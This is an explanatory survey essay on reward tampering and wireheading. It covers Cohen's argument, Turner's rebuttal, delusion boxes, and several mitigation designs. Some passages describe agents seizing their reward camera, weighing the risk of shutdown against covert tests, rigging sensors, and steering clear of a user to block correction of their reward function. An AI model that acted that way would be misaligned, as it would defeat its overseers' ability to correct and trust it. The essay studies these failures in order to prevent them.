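Cohen thinks that a chess program would favour the intended hypothesis strongly enough. "I get a reward when I win" is very simple. The alternative is that a computer on a planet simulates a chess game, and the reward depends on what the computer records. The program has no other use for such a detailed model of the world. It would also struggle to test the alternative, since it can only move pieces. An agent that works in the physical world already has to understand cameras and computers, so it needs very little extra detail to represent the camera hypothesis. The Conversation's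 article states the assumption that the agent has no "strong innate convictions" about such details.

The assumption about cost is harder to assess. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find a cheap test. But he also says that people would switch off an agent that they caught doing anything alarming, and that would cost it all its future reward. Suppose the test costs nothing except a probability q of a permanent shutdown. The expected cost is then q × 0.7 × T, and T cancels from both sides:

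p × 0.3 > q × 0.7

With p = 0.1, the test is worthwhile only if the risk of a shutdown is below about 4%, however far ahead the agent plans. Close supervision could therefore deter an agent that would otherwise experiment, unless it could run the test unnoticed. The figure of 0.3 assumes that the agent could keep control of the camera afterwards. If it couldn't, it would gain less from the test and might not run it.

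### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Cohen's agent looks for the cause of its reward in order to get more of it. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that training produces agents of this kind. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

In Turner's trash-collecting example, a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, which reinforces what the robot has just done. Later the robot learns that the button has this effect. Turner asks why it would then press the button itself. It has never made a decision for the sake of the button, so training has not strengthened any tendency to do that. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that cared about pressing buttons and no longer put trash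 away.

One reply is that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, so it should favour those that pursue reward deliberately. Turner thinks this argument is too broad, because it would support other goals equally well. If the goal in a training environment is also the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people don't have it as their main aim.

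In the interview, Cohen answers without relying on the word "reward". He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must learn early in each game what counts as success. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as information about what to do. Because the score is an observation, the agent can interfere with it, whether or not anyone calls it a reward.

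Cohen also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at collecting reward without trying to. Some people would say that a chess program wants to win, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning. He regards these as two descriptions of the same program, but prefers his own because it makes clear that the program needs a very strong built-in preference for the intended hypothesis, which designers can then check for. He considers evolution a slow optimiser that learns only from what actually happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world could anticipate such situations and adjust the agent for them.

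The two arguments are partly about different agents. Turner accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, but he doesn't think real training leads towards anything like it. He later added a note that his essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which don't learn a model of the world. Cohen's agent learns such a model and uses it to plan. *Reward is not the optimization target* also says that Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a language model. That case could support Cohen's argument, because a language model has usually been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. It may already be capable of the reward-directed reasoning that the trash robot lacked, and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning.

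Researchers who commented on Turner's essay disagreed about how closely reward has to match the task. Paul Christiano argued that an agent would plausibly learn to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. If they differed even slightly, he argued, an agent that thinks about reward would do a little better, and training would favour it. Steve Byrnes replied that the two might match well enough in the first few examples for the agent to become attached to the task. Once it understood its situation, it could avoid experiences that would change that attachment. Wei Dai suggested that an agent that receives its reward as an input might become curious about it and try to raise it. Quintin Pope objected that training can't reinforce a behaviour that the agent never tries.

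The question remains open. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later forum post, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it.

Cohen and Turner agree that the rewards an agent receives in training may fit several goals equally well. They disagree about whether the agent will notice this and investigate. If it doesn't, it will end up pursuing either the number on the box or the number in the camera, whichever its training happened to reinforce.

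An agent may also keep pursuing the wrong goal. The interview discusses a game in which an agent has to reach a star that is always on the right of the screen in training. If the star later appears on the left, the agent might go right anyway. It can try a direction, see what happens and correct itself only if it still receives rewards.

### Caring only about the next few rewards

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the outcome they predict. One is to make the agent myopic, so that it considers only its next reward or its next few when choosing actions. This reduces T in the formula above, so the test is less likely to be worthwhile. For example, an agent that considers only its next five rewards gives up a fifth of them if it loses one to an experiment.

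Myopia therefore removes a motive for running the test, but both hypotheses still fit the data. A myopic agent may also interfere with its reward when doing so takes no planning, as the apple-collecting agents with ordinary approval did when they happened to pass a block.

The designers also have to decide how short a horizon is safe. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the next hour's rewards. But if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour, it could extend its own horizon, so the designers would have to ask how long breaking the clock would take.

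He suggests combining myopia with physical isolation. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, and the agent can only display text. It maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens, although it can learn from earlier sessions. If a detector finds that information might be leaking out, the session ends early. The agent therefore cannot affect the outside world before the door opens, which makes the assumption about gaining power false.

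The operator could still mistake false answers for true ones and reward them. The agent may then learn to give answers that merely seem true, and it can't tell from its reward whether an answer was true. Cohen considers this bad but not disastrous, since the operator could keep adjusting the system until it worked.

### Assuming the worst

A risk-averse agent can be uncertain about the source of its reward and still have no reason to investigate. Cohen and Hutter describe such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the lowest reward for it.

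The table gives an invented example with two models. The reward follows the camera in one model and the operators' satisfaction in the other. The numbers are average rewards per step over a long period, and the test subtracts 0.01 per step.

| Plan | Reward follows the camera | Reward follows the operators' satisfaction | Average at even odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
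| Take control of the camera | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Test, then choose the better plan | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

An agent that maximises expected reward runs the test, because 0.84 is the highest average. The pessimistic agent keeps working, because the test would definitely reduce its reward in the second model and it ignores the possible gain in the first.

The ambiguity remains, and the agent's good behaviour depends on it. If a sheet of paper accidentally fell in front of the camera and changed the reward but not the operators' satisfaction, the simple version of the second model would be false. If no other plausible model predicted a low reward for controlling the camera, the agent's pessimism would no longer stop it from doing so.

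An agent that always expects the worst may also refuse to do anything new. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it when every option looks bad. By watching the mentor, it learns which actions don't lead to disaster, and it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen expects it could do better than the mentor by generalising cautiously from what it has seen. Matching the mentor's reward doesn't show that the agent has found out what the mentor wants.

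### Learning from people instead of rewards

An imitation learner predicts what a person would do in its situation and does that. It receives no reward, so it doesn't need to model whether reward depends on the box or the camera. Cohen would like developers to use imitation rather than his other suggestions. He argues that a good imitator is unlikely to take over the world, because no human ever has and it would be an obvious mistake to predict that one would. He acknowledges that some safety researchers disagree.

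Imitation removes this ambiguity by not using the reward as information. An agent that copies a gardener may produce a fine garden, but it has no signal of whether the garden is what the owner wanted. Its abilities also stay close to those of the people it copies. Quantilising, which the house robot used to choose among good rooms, allows limited optimisation on top of imitation.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches what people do, infers what they are trying to achieve, and then pursues that goal itself. Nobody sends the agent a number, but Cohen points out that the same two kinds of hypothesis arise as with the camera, because the agent still has to observe people's actions through some device.

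Suppose a robot watches recordings of a woman watering her plants. The natural explanation is that she wants the plants to live. But her actions also reliably put a recording of someone watering plants in the robot's memory, and the robot can't rule out from the recordings that this was her goal. If it believed this, it would try to keep recordings of human-like behaviour arriving, which it could do without a living plant or a real person.

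Inverse reinforcement learning therefore moves the ambiguity from rewards to recorded actions. Cohen allows that the agent might find the strange explanation less plausible here than in the camera case. An agent that already knew why people water plants certainly would, but only because of that prior knowledge, since the recordings fit both explanations. The agent must also be able to recognise people. *Embedded Agency* warns that an agent whose ability to identify humans is only statistically decent could again control its own inputs, for instance by satisfying something it has mistaken for a human.

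## A person who treats pleasure and disgust as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2024 that people have to infer their own values, much as the robot tried to infer a woman's values by watching her water her plants. Someone may work towards a goal for years, reach it and find that it means little to them, which suggests that they were wrong about what they valued. On this view, pleasure and disgust are reward signals that people use as evidence of what they value.

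In their example, a diner tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys it, so he concludes that it is good. When someone tells him that he is eating ant larvae, he is disgusted and lowers his opinion of the dish. Someone else then says that the larvae are very healthy. He already values health, so he raises his opinion again, although the news gives him no pleasure. Finally, he thinks about the disgust itself. He knows that he is averse to having any insect in his mouth, so the disgust is weak evidence that this dish conflicts with his values. He partly discounts it, though he may still feel it as he eats.

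### Two causes of one feeling

The last step is an example of explaining away, in which learning that one cause of an event was present makes another cause less likely. Lorell illustrates it with a pavement that could have been wetted by rain or by a sprinkler that comes on at random. If you see that the pavement is wet and then learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely.

Suppose that before the meal the diner thinks there is a 0.5 probability that he is averse to all insects and a 0.2 probability that eating larvae is against his values. Suppose also that these two possibilities are independent, that either would be enough to cause disgust, and that nothing else would cause it.

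| Averse to all insects | Larvae are against his values | Probability before the meal | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.4 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.1 | yes |
| no | no | 0.4 | no |

When he feels disgust, he can rule out the last row. The other three rows add up to 0.6, and larvae are against his values in 0.2 of that, so the probability that larvae are against his values rises from 0.2 to 0.33. If he then learns that he is averse to all insects, only the top two rows remain, and the probability returns to 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. With that aversion, he would have felt disgust whatever his values were, so the likelihood ratio of the feeling is 1.

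The aversion may explain only part of the disgust. Suppose it causes disgust only 60% of the time when larvae are not against his values. The disgust then raises the probability that larvae are against his values from 0.2 to 0.45, and learning about the aversion lowers it only to 0.29.

The diner needs evidence of the aversion from outside this meal to discount his disgust. He might remember that a sweet shaped like a beetle once disgusted him too. Discounting the disgust removes a reason to think the larvae are bad, but it doesn't give him a reason to think they are good.

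### Which feelings count as faults?

A commenter on the essay described a sadist who feels pleasure whenever he hurts somebody but doesn't want to hurt people and avoids it. The commenter suggested that hurting people might still be one of his values, outweighed by others. Lorell replied that the essay's point was different. The pleasure could come from a hardwired response or from valuing other people's pain. Once the sadist is fairly sure that he has the hardwired response, he has less reason to believe that he values their pain.

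The commenter answered that the hardwired pleasure and the wish to make others happy both look like values, though of different kinds. Lorell's reply doesn't settle this, because it assumes that a hardwired response is not itself a value. Also, explaining away the pleasure only returns the sadist to what he believed before he considered it. If he is confident that he doesn't value hurting people, he must have other evidence, such as distress at seeing them suffer.

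In their follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell try to explain what the feelings are evidence of. They imagine a television showing a strange object that exists only in the video. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will be there later, because assuming a single object is the simplest way to explain the pictures. They say a person's values exist in the same sense, to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly explains many of the person's rewards. They acknowledge that people's rewards might not have such an explanation.

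On this view, a change in values differs from a change in beliefs about them. Having children can change a person's rewards for years, which counts as a change in values. Someone who thinks he values power may find that he hates stepping on others to get it. If he would always have hated it, his values haven't changed, and he was wrong about them. Rewards can also be faulty. If half the television screen turns blue, viewers blame the television, because televisions often fail that way. Someone who knows what drugs do can likewise treat a drug rush as a faulty reward.

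Another commenter objected that some drug users say they value the drug and don't regard the rush as a fault. The commenter argued that people disown an urge when they dislike the thought of themselves pursuing it. The authors replied that their model allows for this, since the drug and the thought of pursuing it can bring different rewards, and a person can value the two differently. Their reply explains how two users could reach opposite conclusions about the same rush, but it doesn't show which user is right.

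A third objection concerned rats, which find salt unpleasant until they are short of it. The commenter preferred to say that the rats always value a stable balance in the body, rather than that their values change. The authors agreed, provided this is the most compact account of the rats' rewards.

The same test may not show the diner that his aversion to insects is a fault. The aversion is as regular as anything else he feels, so the most compact account of his rewards might list "no insects" among his values. To treat it as a fault, he needs some idea of how his feelings go wrong, just as the viewers have some idea of how televisions go wrong.

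### What reward corresponds to in people

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a set of conference slides, outlines a more formal version of the theory. The slides start from the two roles of reward in standard reinforcement learning, as the signal the agent learns from and as what the agent tries to obtain. In people, the first role seems to require something simple and innate, while the second requires something a person could care about for its own sake.

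Nativism is the view that reward consists of innate signals from things such as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. It holds that money and other things acquire value by predicting these signals. Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* gives such an account, in which an outcome's reward is roughly its ability to restore the body's internal balance.

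De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism makes science and love mere means of obtaining innate signals, and that it implies the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. Researchers call this wireheading, a word that *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces to experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres. The rats stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. De Font-Reaulx points out that people regard similar behaviour in themselves, such as compulsive scrolling, as pathological, and can resist it on reflection.

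In the goal-based view, reward is achieving goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* offers some support, arguing that people can value completing an activity without first associating it with food or money, and that this process involves the brain's reward circuits.

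De Font-Reaulx objects that people presumably learn new goals, and learning needs a target. If goals provide that target, something else must have guided the learning of the first goals. A defender could reply that the first goals are innate, but that makes the view more nativist. He also objects that a goal such as proving a theorem works very differently in the mind from a response to calories, so one concept of reward is unlikely to cover both.

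In his own view, evidentialism, the innate signal is evidence about a hidden quantity that he calls basic value, and the person pursues that quantity rather than the signal itself. He compares this with sight. The brain uses a signal from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina. He does not claim that basic value exists outside the mind. If a man pursues holiness, his estimates of what is holy explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy.

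Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that in the brain, the immediate liking of food serves as preliminary information about the food's long-run worth, which later information can cancel.

At the same symposium, Sripada offered a rival view in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. Sripada holds that biology or a designer sets the reward function in advance, and that it determines what matters to the agent. If cheese brings a reward of 10 and grapes bring 0, an agent that knows this and makes no mistakes can't choose grapes over cheese. Sripada rejects the suggestion that an agent could correct a bad reward function through experience, as a Bayesian reasoner corrects bad starting beliefs. Sripada argues that the agent's value estimates correspond to the Bayesian's beliefs, which change, while its reward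 function corresponds to the standard of accuracy for those beliefs, which stays fixed.

This point partly applies to evidentialism too, because basic value stays fixed while the agent learns. The agent can discover what it was pursuing all along but cannot learn to pursue something else. The two views differ over whether a high reward can mislead the agent, as do the constitutive and evidential readings of reward.

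In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that rewards and value estimates don't include everything a person values. In one example, Masha has given up the religious law she grew up with, yet she still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy. Aronowitz thinks that some of her old values survive in the way she divides up her options. If so, a model that takes the options as given and represents only how much she values each one will miss those old values.

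### A hidden parameter

In de Font-Reaulx's model, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent receives an observation after each step, which may be a feeling, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ P(observation | s, a, s′, θ) × old belief in θ

The agent then estimates how good a state is by averaging over the possible values of θ, weighted by its belief in each. The update resembles the one the agent in the corridor used to find its position, except that here the agent is trying to find out what it values.

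Suppose a woman doesn't know whether she values healthy food or only sweet food. A bowl of vegetable soup leaves her feeling good with probability 0.6 if she values health and 0.3 if she values sweetness. Each time she feels good after soup, the odds that she values health double, so three such bowls turn even odds into 8 to 1.

De Font-Reaulx states that the agent's beliefs converge on the true θ if its model is correct, its evidence is not systematically misleading, and its experiences distinguish the possibilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value and the agent assumes that it does.

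The figures of 0.6 and 0.3 describe how the woman's feelings depend on her values, and she can learn from her feelings only if those figures are roughly correct. If they are wrong, she may grow more confident in a wrong conclusion. The house robot that treated reward only as evidence could do as badly as one that maximised it, for much the same reason.

### When ordinary learning gets the value right

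An agent may not need Bayes' rule at all. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow each state. After moving from s to s′ and receiving r, it computes the error δ and corrects its estimate by a fraction α of it:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = old V(s) + α × δ

For example, a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, which is worth 1. If both estimates were 0, the error is 1, so the mouse's estimate for the sound rises. De Font-Reaulx cites research that found this error in the activity of dopamine neurons.

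He shows that the same rule can learn basic value if r is only a noisy signal of it. A sufficient condition is that the signal is unbiased:

average signal after (s, a, s′) = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Here θ* is the true value of θ. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 1 and gives the eater a signal of 0, 1 or 2 equally often. A single signal is unreliable, but the average is 1, so the estimate settles at 1 if α shrinks at a suitable rate. If α stayed at 1, the estimate for a final meal would equal the latest signal. The result also assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and keeps visiting every state. The rule learns the value of the agent's current behaviour, so the agent must also improve that behaviour to learn the best achievable value.

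De Font-Reaulx describes an agent that fails because its basic value is healthy eating but its signal responds to sugar. Suppose a salad has a basic value of 1 and a signal of 0.2, while a cake has a basic value of 0.1 and a signal of 0.9. The agent estimates the cake's value at 0.9 and the salad's at 0.2, so it eats cake. Eating more meals makes these estimates more stable but no more accurate.

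If a signal overstates the value of every food by the same amount, an agent choosing a single meal will still pick the right one. The same is true of the inflated scores under decoupled approval.

The temporal-difference rule cannot discount a signal because of its source. If disgust lowers the diner's estimate for larvae, the calculation doesn't include his knowledge of his aversion. De Font-Reaulx also gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. That change comes from reasoning, before any new reward arrives. An agent that learns only by the temporal-difference rule has to rely on its signal being unbiased, whereas a Bayesian agent can correct a bias it knows about.

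### Would such an agent manufacture its own reward?

De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent that treats reward as evidence would not wirehead, because it would be deliberately giving itself misleading evidence about what it is trying to achieve. He compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know how it works.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows that treating reward as evidence is not enough. In its example, a chess program assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to it being worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The program can rig its sensor to report 1.

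Suppose the program evaluates a plan to lose on purpose with a rigged sensor. It would receive a reward of 1 in a lost position. If it interprets this reward as though the sensor worked, it will become certain that losing is worth 1. It therefore values the plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. The paper proves that an agent that updates this way values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

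The program fails to account for having rigged the sensor when it interprets the reward. The rigged sensor reports 1 whatever losing is worth, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the program should keep its original probabilities. Losing is then worth (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1), or −1/3, so the neutral position is better. The program's beliefs are also inconsistent if it already predicts that it will become certain after rigging the sensor, because rigging it provides no new evidence.

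De Font-Reaulx's claim therefore holds in this example for an agent that knows how its own actions affect the signal. The paper says that giving an agent this knowledge directly would probably solve the problem, but that designers may rarely be able to specify it correctly. It instead proposes forbidding any action that makes the agent's forecast of its observed reward differ from its forecast of the true reward. This rule forbids losing with a rigged sensor, because the program assigns probability 1 to observing a reward of 1 but only 1/3 to the true reward being 1.

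In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state with a rigged sensor and the highest reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with a working sensor. It learned to predict the true reward using two states where the researchers guaranteed that the sensor worked.

An agent that disregards a manufactured reward also needs some other evidence of what it values. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagined someone whose brain loses all its reward signals and who is given a controller to program new ones, and asked how rewards the person had made could be evidence of anything. The authors replied that the person would still remember roughly what they valued and could use this to restore the old rewards, as an engineer might restore a lost database from a backup. They added that a mind that had never had values or rewards would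 have no reason to choose one setting over another. The person's remembered values come from earlier rewards, and rewards programmed to match them would provide no new evidence.

The agent must also doubt that pleasure itself is what it values. Suppose a day of pressing a pleasure button is worth 1 if pleasure is basic value and 0 if it isn't, while a day's work is worth 0.7 either way. An agent that gives a probability above 0.7 to pleasure being basic value will press the button, even if it misreads no evidence. Its past pleasures may not help it decide, because they could fit both possibilities equally well, just as the rewards from the camera fitted both the box and the camera.

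Many learning agents don't reason about the source of their reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small simulated world. Each agent also had three needs that grew over time, and it received extra reward for relieving them by exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Some agents had an additional action that reset all three needs at once. Agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

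The agents failed even though completing the task could earn more reward than resetting. Metoyer proved that relieving needs could never earn more than 0.75 in total per episode, and in all 200 layouts checked, some way of completing the task earned more than that. The best routes Metoyer found with the reset available used it once or twice and still reached the goal, but the trained agents chose among their actions almost at random. In a follow-up experiment, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough for the agents to learn the task in every run.

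## An agent that can alter its own inputs

The reset action in Metoyer's experiment changed only three numbers. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider an agent that can rewrite everything it perceives. Each observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. The box runs a program that turns one observation into another, and the agent writes this program as part of its action. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that turns every reward into 1, or every camera image into a picture of a finished job.

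The box stands for anything a capable agent might do to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that supplies its reward.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI. Each learns how its environment works and plans to maximise its utility, a number that depends on the history of its actions and observations. The table shows what gives each agent utility and whether it would use the box.

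| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Yes | It can set its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes | The box can produce those observations sooner than work can |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can make the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
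| Knowledge-seeking | Learning about its environment | Not consistently | It learns little from observations that it wrote itself |

Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent gives a probability p to the box existing, and expects an average reward of r per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Doing without it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent would get full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

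p > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

With r = 0.7, this threshold is about 0.77. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to reach the confidence it needs.

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose honest work takes ten steps and the box can display the required observations in three. If the agent assigns probability p to the box working, the expected utility is at least p ÷ 8 for using the box and at most 1 ÷ 1,024 for honest work. The agent will therefore use the box even if p is only 1%.

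The knowledge-seeking agent looks for observations it considered improbable, because these rule out the most theories about its environment. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that only wants to learn has no reason to do anyone's task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) also points out that the argument may fail if the box can generate random observations, and that the agent might still take harmful actions to gain knowledge.

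The reinforcement-learning agent can use the delusion box to alter its reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged, so it may still see that the task isn't done. Its reward is then no evidence of success, but this doesn't matter to an agent that seeks the reward itself. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they also lose information about the world.

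In a second version of the thought experiment, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simple case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent that only tries to survive. It can give itself full reward for as long as its code stays intact, so it concentrates on protecting the code. They present these results as arguments rather than complete proofs.

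### Utility computed from a model of the world

The agents that use the box all get their utility from observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the states in that model. Hibbard compares this with how he judges whether his dogs are happy when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in his mental model rather than about what he can see or hear.

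The agent usually can't be certain of the hidden state, so it averages over the possibilities:

utility of a history = the sum over all hidden states z of P(z | history) × utility of z

If a state is worth 1 when the task has succeeded and 0 otherwise, this sum is P(success | history). A picture the agent has placed in front of its own camera doesn't raise that probability, provided the agent's model includes the effect of placing it there.

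In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable in the environment is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent observes the variable directly and has to predict its value at the next step, but it can also replace what it observes with any value.

If utility depended on the observed value, the agent could make every observation match its prediction and score 1 at every step. With model-based utility, it has to predict the variable's actual value. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it kept replacing its observations, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

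The agent keeps observing because the variable changes unpredictably. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe. It also wouldn't gain utility by altering its observations, so it would have no particular reason to use the box.

Hibbard gives two worked examples of his proposal but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. A utility function such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" works only if the agent can find John Smith and his health in the model. The description might match nothing, or more than one thing. An agent whose model contains both the magic box and the camera pointed at it could still base its utility on the camera instead of the box. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching procedure exists,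 and thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work.

The model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. But an agent could have a good model of almost everything and still be wrong about one sensor.

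### Where an action can break in

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses these cases with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it may affect. If a program computes the reward from a camera image, the main chain is

action → state of the world → observation → reward function → reward

The designer wants the agent to raise its reward by changing the state of the world, for example by delivering a parcel. But the agent's action may also affect two later parts of the chain.

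- **Between the state and the observation.** A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The reward function is intact, but the agent has tampered with its input.
- **At the reward function.** Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. An agent could use it to rewrite the program that computes the score. An agent that corrupts the feedback used to train a reward function also belongs here.

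An agent can have a motive to influence something for the sake of reward only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's action through that thing to the reward. Even then, the agent may have no such motive, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another.

An agent can also get reward without success and without tampering. The boat that circled the lagoon altered neither the score program nor its inputs. Agents in Metoyer's experiments got reward both with and without tampering. The reset action tampered with inputs by changing the needs from which the program computed the reward. Some agents instead kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. In the second case the reward function and its inputs worked as designed, so evidence that nobody has tampered with a reward channel is not enough to show that a reward means success.

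Tampering could become more attractive if a designer tries to protect the reward by computing it from a camera that the agent doesn't use. The agent can cover that camera and still see with its own, whereas covering a shared camera would deprive it of information that it needs for its work.

### Planning when the reward function can change

The paper illustrates tampering with the reward function in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. Two settings, one for diamonds and one for rocks, determine whether each object brings a reward of 1 or −1. Both start out wrong, so the agent gets 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent passes the user, the settings change to the correct values. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a particular square.

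A standard agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything. One remedy, which the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves, is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. If diamonds currently count as −1, a plan that changes their value to 1 and then collects them scores badly.

Once its reward function has changed, the agent will nevertheless act on the new one, so its later actions may undo its earlier ones. When planning, an agent can account for this or ignore it.

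An agent that takes changes to its reward function into account predicts what it will do after each possible change. It foresees that if it passes the user, it will start to collect diamonds, which are worth −1 by its current reward function. It therefore avoids both the user and the settings, and collects rocks. This agent doesn't tamper with the settings, but it keeps the user from correcting a mistake in its reward function.

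An agent that ignores future changes to its aim plans as though it will always pursue its current one, so it has no reason to avoid the user or flip the settings. It passes the user on its way, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

Other designs treat the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants. If the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible to learn what they want. The designer must tell the agent how the corrections depend on the user's wishes, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this from its data. Alternatively, the agent can work out what its reward function would have become if it had followed some harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then pursue that reward. Such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

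Unlike decoupled approval, which changes how an agent learns from its scores, these designs change how it evaluates its plans. They depend on assumptions about the environment. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

### A practical test

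*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method. The agent learns to predict its reward and to estimate the long-term value of its actions. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the program simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores the two resulting policies with the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score.

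One test used a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10, although the true reward still favours diamonds. Standard agents learned to exploit the switch. Agents using the new method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, both in this test and in the six other simulated tasks.

The method requires some early experience in which the agent can't exploit the reward. In a box-moving task, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough for all ten runs to avoid the exploit. Without this preparation, the method did no better than ordinary training. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's score for each policy is always within ε of that policy's true value, the agent will reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than 2ε. They can't guarantee that ε is small. For example, if the agent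 has already learned to value the targets in the boat race, the method won't stop it from circling the lagoon.

In another task, an agent has to water tomatoes, but if it steps into a bucket, every square looks like a watered tomato. The method worked only when the researchers scored the simulated policies with a model that tracked the real tomatoes. An agent that judges its future by its current reward function can still prefer the bucket if that function receives the false images.

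### A picture taped to the lens

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* considers the same problem in another version of the rocks and diamonds grid. The agent now sees only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest image of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a particular square, as if taping a small picture to the camera lens. The fake diamonds stay in the same place in its view as it moves, but trying to add a fifth removes them all.

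The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and going to the goal area. A program that receives only the latest image can't distinguish this from success, because a real diamond and a picture of one look the same.

A history-based reward function receives every observation and action so far. The paper's suggested function for this grid gives a reward only if the agent takes one step up, one step right and then stops, which puts the diamond in the goal area. The same approach works for any task that a deterministic policy can reliably complete, because the designer can reward the agent only as long as its history matches that policy. But a designer who knew the right steps could program them directly, so a useful reward function has to recognise success however the agent achieves it.

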